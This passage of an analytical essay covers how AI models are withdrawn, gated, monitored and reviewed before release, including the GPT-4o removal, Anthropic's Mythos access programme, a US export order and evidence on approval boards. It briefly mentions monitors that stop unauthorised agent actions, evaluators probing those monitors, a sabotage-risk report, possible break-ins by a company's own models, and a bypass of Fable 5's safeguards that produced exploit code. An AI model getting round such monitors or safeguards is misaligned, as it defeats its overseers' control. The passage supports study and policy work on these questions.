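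Withdrawing a model is harder when people have come to rely on it. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, who began protesting within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return. VentureBeat reported that all paying users got it back and that Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

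*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest. About 13% described depending on the model, for example in their work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Lai concluded that the forced removal helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so we can't tell from them how common these feelings were among all users.

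OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It removed the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Shortly before the removal, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described people trying to recreate the model. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts about the dispute and argues that a newer model does not necessarily replace an old one effectively for the people who used it.

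*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that people can become attached to a model tuned to their emotions and oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. If so, the users whom a flattering model harms most may also object most strongly to losing it. Two weeks' notice is reasonable for an ordinary retirement but far too long for a dangerous model. At launch, a developer could tell users which faults would lead the developer to withdraw the model without notice, and it could keep the previous model running so that users have something to return to.

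A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. The closest comparison in ordinary software is a phone app, but Google can still switch off a feature in an app that fetches its settings from Google's servers. A model runs from its weights without contacting the developer, and anyone who has them can train away its refusals and leave out the misuse classifiers. The developer therefore has to take any precautions before publishing the weights. For example, it could host the model for six months and publish them only if nothing serious had gone wrong.

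Theft has the same effect, but nobody chose the risk, and the developer may never find out who has the copies. It can also happen before any launch review, so a staged release offers little protection against it.

Knowledge is the hardest thing to take back, although some of it loses its value. When Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, found flaws in widely used software, Anthropic described only those that the software's makers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the details, so that it could later prove what it had found without helping attackers now. Once people install the fixes, the details will be of little use to an attacker, but there is no such fix for instructions on making a virus more contagious.

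### Stopping one task

A developer can also stop a single task and leave the model running for everyone else. The monitors that OpenAI released with Astra can stop the model if it appears to be doing something unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI may then ask the user to review the action before the task continues. If other software is calling the model, the task ends instead.

OpenAI warns that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks unrelated to computer security. Even a very accurate monitor would often interrupt legitimate work, because nearly all tasks are harmless. Suppose again that 100 of 100 million daily tasks are harmful. A monitor that stops 99% of the harmful tasks and 0.1% of the others would stop 99 harmful tasks and about 100,000 harmless ones a day. If each mistaken stop delayed a user by five minutes, users would lose more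 than 8,000 hours a day.

People who see a thousand false alarms for every real one will probably approve the next flagged action without reading the alarm. Asking the user for approval is also useless against misuse, because a criminal will approve the action. It works best when the model is about to do something its user never wanted, such as deleting files. Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If it halts halfway through moving a company's records, it may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

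Anthropic uses a gentler method for hacking requests, in which an older model answers when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them is still unlikely to get anything dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier it added in June blocks more than 99% of attempts at the bypass that had worried the government, but also flags more harmless coding requests. To reduce this burden on security professionals, Anthropic gives approved organisations weaker safeguards and fewer interruptions through a programme described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

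### Claude Mythos Preview

A company can limit who uses a model instead of releasing it to everyone or holding it back entirely. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 with no plan for general release. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

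Anthropic reasoned in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that other developers would soon have similar models and might be less careful with them, so defenders needed a head start. It gave access to the model to eleven launch partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use. Everyone else could read about the model in its published system card, which was 244 pages long according to *The Deferral Trap*.

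On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations for which a breach of their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing them. The number of repairs installed would therefore measure the head start better than the number of flaws found.

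In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general access to such hacking abilities. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public. The release is consistent with that statement because Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards that block most hacking work, including harmless requests. Anthropic had not yet worked out how to let defenders through while keeping attackers out, so it made the safeguards broad enough that it did not need to tell them apart.

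After the June withdrawal, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations once the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In October, it opened three levels of access to security teams that apply and qualify. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the arrangement in December, in which the public can use Fable 5.2 and vetted organisations can use the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. By default, Anthropic keeps data from their use for 30 days to look for misuse.

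Access limits of this kind work like feature flags. Everyone uses the same model, and the developer switches on particular abilities for particular people. This is far less wasteful than withholding a whole model because of one dangerous skill. But it depends on the developer vetting people well, and a vetted organisation can still employ someone dishonest or have its password stolen.

### Who gets to choose the users

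The main objection to limited access is that it gives the developer too much power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI was also deciding which defenders could use a less restricted version of GPT-5.5. A security company with access may find flaws that its competitors cannot. The developers can also make money from a model they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

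The first recipients were mostly American companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic declined to name the 150 groups it added next, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). This secrecy may be justified, because attackers could target anyone known to have the model, but it prevents outsiders from checking for favouritism. Governments gain power too. Stanciuc's *Who decides who gets to use a piece of software?* (2026) argued that the precedent set by the US government's June order would remain even if the government reversed it.

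Defenders of limited access can reply that refusing release would concentrate power even more. Full release would spread the power widely, but attackers would get it on the same day as the people repairing the software. Many benefits reach people who don't have access to the model. When the Linux Foundation uses Mythos to fix a flaw, everyone who installs the new version is safer.

The group has also grown. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency received access. The advantage may not last, because in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

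These replies are convincing when limited access is a short head start for repairing shared software. They are weaker if limited access becomes permanent, or if the restricted model gives companies an advantage unrelated to security. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced tools, but about 200 had them after the June expansion.

A developer could reduce the danger by publishing its criteria, explaining each rejection, and setting a date when the restrictions end unless it justifies them again. It could also let someone else choose who gets access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing, though it did not say whether that body would decide who gets the model.

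## Adding a reviewer outside the company

A company suffers from its own outages, but much of the harm from an AI model falls on people outside the company. Even a conscientious internal reviewer therefore works for people who gain from a release and bear only part of the risk.

Lawmakers could narrow this gap by making the company pay for harm to others. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law, which calls for liability for severe harm. Khan thinks liability would give the blueprint's other duties their force, but notes that OpenAI offers only one principle and leaves lawmakers to turn it into a workable standard. Liability works best when a court can trace the harm to one model and the company can afford to compensate the victims. It is a weak deterrent against a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

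The alternative is to add an outside reviewer, who doesn't need the launch to succeed but knows less about the model and usually sees only what the company shows them.

### Evaluators the company invites

Most outside testing happens by invitation. METR had access to GPT-5 for about four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025, and measured how well the model could work alone on long software tasks. OpenAI also let METR read some of the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training that METR could not have settled by testing. But METR could not delay the release, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication.

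Reviewing a company's argument is different from testing its model. In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low, but criticised parts of the reasoning. A reviewer can find a missing step in the argument that no test would reveal. However, the reviewer would have to inspect the company's monitors to confirm a claim that they cover all internal use.

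Giving outside reviewers staff-like access partly solves this. By late 2026, METR and other outside evaluators had access at Anthropic similar to that of its own employees. An evaluator with this access can search the company's records, question its engineers and try to get past its monitors. The flaws that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring show why this is worthwhile, as does Anthropic's incomplete first search for break-ins by its models.

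Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may start to see things as the staff do. They also sign confidentiality agreements, and the company can stop inviting them. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one pressure, but it still needs their cooperation. A contract could help by setting a minimum term and letting evaluators say publicly that they disagree, even if the details stay secret. It could also require the company to send the evaluators' objections to its board before a release.

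### Government testing bodies

A government tester has a public duty and may have access to classified information about attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested Astra, has no legal power to demand a model or stop its release, so it relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Its results are still valuable, because a company that has seen an embarrassing finding before launch will have a harder time claiming ignorance afterwards.

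The American equivalent is part of NIST, the federal standards institute. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now called CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes much the same work. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. NIST lists no power for it to block a release.

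In May 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with three more developers, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. It has few resources for this much work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why its AI safety reports had stopped.

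The centre's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more attention and money. It could also make it harder for testers to publish results the president dislikes.

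### The order against Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order led Anthropic to switch off both models. The government's testing centre did not have the power the department used.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little.

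The government may still have been right to worry. A bypass that yields only minor help today might be a first step towards a more serious one, and officials had just learned that the safeguards could fail. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to the problem. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and argued that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt their new releases.

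Officials have given an incomplete account of how they reached the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, testified to Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member of Congress asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the testing centre.

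Anthropic's account makes the centre's role puzzling. The company says the centre's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic has an interest in reporting this, and the researchers may have tested the original safeguards only after the order. Even strong safeguards might be too weak for a very dangerous model. Without a published evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether the people who stopped the release had considered the researchers' findings.

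The department let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Four days later it withdrew the whole licence requirement in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, complains that the administration never explained its decision or said which changes had made the model acceptable. The next company to face such an order can therefore learn little from this case.

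### Whether access to a model is an export

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation meant to keep American technology away from the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia.

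Kessler told Congress that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This makes them quick, but it also lets one department stop a model without persuading any other.

The law firm Mayer Brown calls two parts of the government's position novel. The letter treated the model itself as controlled technology, while an abandoned January 2025 rule had covered only model weights. It also treated remote use as an export. The bureau had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if the user didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the bureau lacked this power.

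Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the strongest argument for the government's side. A foreign company could ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, so access might amount to handing over the technology. The essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes, with much labour, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis is "novel and uncertain".

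A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order overturned. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never rule on whether it was lawful.

Export law is also poorly suited to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the letter would have left every American criminal free to use Fable 5 but barred a hospital in an allied country from using it to find flaws in its own systems. The order stopped the release completely only because Anthropic had no way to comply more narrowly.

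### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

Two weeks later, the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first such request to an American AI company before a release.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. The two descriptions differ on whether officials could reject a customer.

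The centre tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source told reporters on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". The general release followed two days later. A White House official rejected the description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

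The official relied on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", using a classified test of hacking ability. A model dangerous only in biology would apparently not count.

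The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because the order leaves agencies' existing powers under other laws untouched. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law to act against Fable 5 ten days later.

After June, OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing a request could have consequences. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's process. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. This fairly describes the pressure on a company, although a true licensing system would normally tell applicants what they have to prove and let them appeal.

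The administration finished the framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished in mid-October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. In September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary pact, without saying how his administration would check on them.

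The Commerce Department does not appear to have publicly cleared or restricted another American model since July. The website of the department's centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Such an assessment can warn users, but it can't stop people from downloading the model.

### What three sets of rules require before release

California, New York and the European Union require developers to explain their safety work, but none of them makes developers wait for an official's approval before releasing a model.

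California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law gives no official the power to block a model's release because the report describes too much risk.

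New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law much closer to California's. The amended law requires developers to publish a framework, issue a report when they release a model, and give notice of incidents within 72 hours. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, but doesn't let the office veto releases.

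The EU's code of practice gives companies a detailed way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a company signs. A company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to assess a model's systemic risks, judge for itself whether they are acceptable, and go ahead only if they are. It must normally give the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time it puts the model on the market. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

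Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, evaluate it and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission authority to stop a model, but mostly after release. Like the OpenAI board's power to reverse a release, that authority comes too late for a model whose weights the developer has published.

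The table compares the outside checks that now exist.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer can see | When the review happens | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited evaluator | The model, and the company's answers to questions | Usually in the last weeks before release | None |
| Evaluator with staff-like access | Internal records, systems and staff as well | Throughout the year, while the company allows it | None |
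| Outside reviewer of a risk report | The company's argument and supporting evidence | After the company has drafted the report | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | The model and its safeguards, by agreement | Before or after release | None |
| CAISSI | The model and its safeguards, by agreement | Before or after release | None of its own |
| US Commerce Department | What testers and informants tell it | So far, after release | Claimed in June 2026, on uncertain legal grounds |
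| Officials in California and New York | Company reports and notices of incidents | At release and afterwards | None |
| European Commission | Safety reports, and the model on demand | At release and afterwards | Can require withdrawal |

### The case for a mandatory gate

Sexton argues that a frontier model should have to pass a review before release, because developers can withdraw from a voluntary system at any time. The developers most likely to withdraw are those that have something to hide or have fallen behind and can't tolerate a delay. A mandatory review would also make rivals wait, which would ease the pressure on companies that want to be careful.

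Sexton compares AI models with medicines, nuclear technology and cars. Medicines are the most useful comparison, because an American drug company must show a regulator that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Cars are a weaker comparison, because American carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards and the regulator can force a recall later. This is closer to the European arrangement for AI. However, a developer can't recall stolen model weights the way a carmaker can recall cars with bad brakes.

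The two leading companies disagree about whether the government should be able to block a release. OpenAI's blueprint would require a federal evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block the model. Khan contrasts this with a proposal that Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. In its statement objecting to the order against Fable 5, Anthropic repeated that it wanted the government to have this power, and asked for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

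### The case against it

Anyone who can block a model for being dangerous could also block it for other reasons. The Center for American Progress points out that the Trump administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models. The Center also imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or approving a company in which the president's family had invested while holding back a competitor. It has no evidence that either has happened.

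But the government that issued the June order officially had no licensing system. Its refusal to create one didn't prevent the intervention, and it left Anthropic without published criteria or an agreed way to appeal. Fear of political misuse is therefore a better argument for limiting the power than for leaving it undefined. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure and court review. A law could also make such an order lapse after 30 days unless the government published its evidence or showed it to a judge in private.

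Delay is harder to design around. Developers release new models every few months, while a government agency can take years to approve a product. Officials also have the same reason as internal reviewers to be too cautious. Delaying a model that repairs software can itself be dangerous, since attackers may find flaws in the meantime that the model could have fixed.

Large companies can absorb the cost of a review more easily than small ones. A review that cost $10 million in staff time and lost sales would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% for one with $50 million. Khan warns that OpenAI's blueprint would impose a cost on startups just as they reach the frontier, and that the outcome depends on where lawmakers set the threshold and who pays. Few startups can afford to train a frontier model, so a high threshold would spare most of them. The government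 could also pay for the tests.

A national gate also doesn't cover models from other countries, such as the open-weight models that Chinese developers publish. Like the competitor clauses in companies' own policies, this objection is persuasive when the risk is misuse, but not when it is a model's own unauthorised actions.

Some opponents of direct government approval prefer licensed private auditors. Sexton describes how this would work under the FRONTIER Act, a bill two House members introduced in July. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model, even during development. Private auditors could probably hire experts faster than a government agency. But the companies would pay the auditors who judged them, and a politician would still hold the final power. Sexton's strongest criticism is that the bill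 never requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether it should be released.

### When the deadline passes

Any gate depends on testing capacity to work, because an evaluator that can neither block a release nor finish in time does not constrain the developer. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if the evaluator had not finished by a deadline, so Khan concludes that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

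Suppose the testing centre has two teams, and a thorough evaluation occupies one team for 30 days. The centre can evaluate about 24 models a year, which is probably enough for five or six leading companies if their launches are evenly spaced. But companies tend to launch in clusters, often to match a rival. If four of them submit models in the same week and the deadline is 30 days, the centre will finish two evaluations, and the other two models will be released unexamined. If an unfinished review postponed the release, the last two companies would instead launch a month late.

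A shortage of testers therefore harms the public under the first rule and the companies under the second. The companies have far more influence over the centre's budget than the public does, and would use it if their launches depended on the centre. Under the first rule, a company worried about its model has a reason to submit it in a busy month and answer questions slowly.

Strict postponement also has a serious fault, because a government could block a model by doing nothing, without giving any reason that a court could examine. If the review period started only when the evaluators had the model, the tools and the answers they asked for, companies couldn't use it up by stalling. If the evaluators hadn't finished after 30 days, the law could permit release to a limited group of vetted users while the evaluation continued for another 30 days. The evaluators would then have to publish an objection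 or let the general release go ahead.

None of this would work on the centre's present budget. Sexton, who puts that budget at $15 million, wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. Evaluators also need agreed ways to measure the dangers. Khan notes that there is no accepted test for loss of control, or for how far AI has begun to speed up its own development. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the centre would develop such tests with the companies, and Congress would override state laws such as California's. If Congress overrode those laws before the tests were ready, developers would temporarily have fewer duties than they have now.

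## Testing whether the gate works

An approval gate always takes time and money, and it is worth having only if it prevents harm. The evidence that gates prevent harm is thin, even in industries that have used them for decades.

### Approval boards in software

Many large companies require someone outside the development team, often a committee called a change advisory board, to approve changes to their software. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* examined whether this helps. DORA, a research programme now part of Google Cloud, surveys people who build and run software. It groups teams by how often they release, how long a finished change takes to reach users, how quickly they recover from failures and what share of their changes fail.

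People whose organisations had this kind of formal approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Its data instead supported the idea that approvals can make failures more common by slowing releases, which leads developers to put more changes into each release and makes it riskier. DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team check each change, with automated tests to catch most faults. A clear approval process also seemed to help, since people who understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the highest-performing group.

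These figures are weaker evidence against approval boards than they look. Almost 1,000 people answered the survey, and DORA recruited them through mailing lists, social media and their acquaintances. DORA questioned them only once, so the survey can't show whether boards made teams worse or struggling organisations set up boards. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals. Two of its four measures track speed, so a board that delays every change pushes a team towards the bottom group even if it prevents some failures.

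The survey was also bad at detecting drops in failure rates. DORA's *Survey Questions* for 2019 asked people to estimate their share of failed changes by choosing from six bands, the lowest being 0–15%. A board that cut failures from 12% to 3% would have left its team in the same band. The report is also unclear about what earlier research found. Read literally, one sentence means that heavy approval processes were associated with fewer failures, but the next paragraph cites the same research as finding no such benefit.

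DORA has since improved its questions. A newer set of its *Survey Questions* asks for the exact percentage of changes that fail, and for the share of releases that were unplanned repairs of faults users had noticed. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) explains that the second figure, the rework rate, includes defects that reach users without causing an immediate failure. Such defects are closer to the way AI models cause harm. But DORA's advice on approvals, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 results.

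*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, analysed more than a million changes that firms made in 2019. Review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected nothing all year. Major changes still caused an incident 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. The FCA suggested that many boards coordinate changes more than they check them.

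But major changes are more complicated, and they might have failed even more often without a board. Emergency changes, which get a faster review, caused new incidents only 1.5% of the time. This is weak evidence against the full review, because an incident is often already open when engineers make an emergency change, so they may not record another. The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents. Perhaps reviewers improve with practice, or well-run firms reorganise less often.

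Octopus Deploy, which sells software for automating releases, surveyed financial firms. Fleming's *How regulated organizations accelerate through smart approvals* reports that firms that required one approval had median delivery scores three times as high as firms that required six, and that committees slowed releases most. Because the survey measured only speed, it is little help in judging whether approvals prevent harm.

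An experiment could settle that question for ordinary software. A firm could randomly assign half of its changes to a board and compare the failure rates. If the usual rate is *p*₁ and the board lowers it to *p*₂, the number of changes needed in each half, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The firm would need about 2,900 changes in each half to detect a fall from 1.6% to 0.8%. The firms in the FCA's sample averaged 35,000 changes a year, so a typical one could finish in two months. An AI company with ten releases a year would need 580 years.

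### Surgical checklists

Hospitals can study their checks more easily, because they perform many operations and record every death. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. The surgical team stopped at three points to check, for example, the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether any sponges were missing. Deaths fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients before the checklist to 0.8% of 3,955 after, and complications fell from 11% to 7%.

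Hospitals around the world then adopted the checklist, including those in Ontario, where the government made them publish how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced a checklist. The death rate within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was large enough to make a fall of much more than 20% unlikely, so it all but rules out the drop of almost half that Haynes and colleagues had found.

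One explanation is that Ontario had less to gain. Its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate in the eight hospitals after they adopted it. In the 2009 study, the death rate fell clearly only at the hospitals in poorer places, from 2.1% to 1.0%. At the hospitals in richer places, it went from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that was not statistically significant.

The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so part of the fall could have come from other improvements or from staff taking more care because researchers were watching.

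A third explanation is that many staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued this in an editorial published with the study. Hospitals used the checklist in more than 90% of operations, but this figure was self-reported.

In *Incidents, PRRs, and Psychological Safety*, the software engineer Nora Jones applies a broader criticism to production readiness reviews. She quotes the view of Robert Wears, a doctor who studied hospital safety, that many patient safety programmes are "naive transfers" of something that worked elsewhere. People copy the checklist but not the conditions that made it work. In the eight hospitals, those conditions included local leaders who wanted the checklist and taught their colleagues to use it.

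*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) gives some support to Leape and Wears. In this trial, surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. So the checklist can help in a rich country if staff use it properly. The Ontario result probably reflects both poor use and a low starting risk.

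An AI company that copies another firm's launch checklist could easily repeat Ontario's experience. Jones suggests finding out whether new employees know why the review exists and whether people feel able to question parts of it. A company could also test whether it has copied only the list by picking five items at random and asking a reviewer what each one is for and what result would fail it.

### Measures for a model gate

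An AI company releases too few models to test its gate by experiment, so it has to rely on indirect signs that the gate works. Five of these signs are fairly easy to collect, though each can be misleading.

The most obvious measure is the share of reviews that changed or stopped a release. If a company's reviews never change anything, they may be a formality. But Alves used reviews to check important services before large commercial events, and the reviews either revealed blind spots or confirmed that the team was well prepared. Developers may also fix faults before a review because they expect it to be strict, in which case the gate works even if no release is stopped.

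The number of refusals is an especially poor measure of whether a gate works. At Grafana Labs (2021), which makes monitoring software, a product passes its review once the team has fixed the problems, so no product is ever finally refused. The reviews, which took two to three months, still found problems, including missing index files that could have taken down a service. When there are few releases, a gate may also refuse none by chance. A gate that refuses one release in ten on average has about a 35% chance of refusing none of the next ten. A high share of releases changed after review can also be misleading, because reviewers who want to look useful can ask for trivial changes.

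A company can check whether anyone had time to read the final evidence by measuring how long before the decision it arrived. At NASA, the crucial argument about *Challenger*'s seals took place the evening before the launch. The interval alone isn't enough, because reviewers who have followed the tests for months may need little time at the end, and a report can sit unread for two weeks. The company should therefore also record how many hours reviewers spent on the evidence, and if new results arrive, it should measure the interval from those instead.

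Criteria that change after the results are known are a worse sign, particularly if the change lets a model pass. Some of these changes are legitimate, because a test can turn out to be faulty. The company can report the result under both the old and the new criterion, and let someone who doesn't need the release decide which applies. Alves often revised the review questions between rounds, which is also reasonable, since the next team knows the new questions beforehand. Finding no changes made after the results were known is reassuring only if the criteria are precise, because a rule as vague as "the model must be sufficiently safe" can be reinterpreted without being changed.

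Exceptions are conditional approvals that let a company release a model before it meets every criterion. They are easy to count, and a backlog of old ones is a bad sign. But a company that records every exception will look worse than one whose managers grant them verbally. Staff can also close an exception on paper without finishing the work, as happened with NASA's record of the seal problem, so an auditor should check a few closed exceptions as well as the open ones.

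The most direct measure is the number of harms later found from releases that passed review. But a company that doubles its monitoring may find twice as many harms without having become any less careful. Recent releases also look safer than old ones because their harms have had less time to surface. The measure also can't detect when reviewers wrongly refuse a model, because no one sees whether it would have caused harm if released.

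### Planting faults

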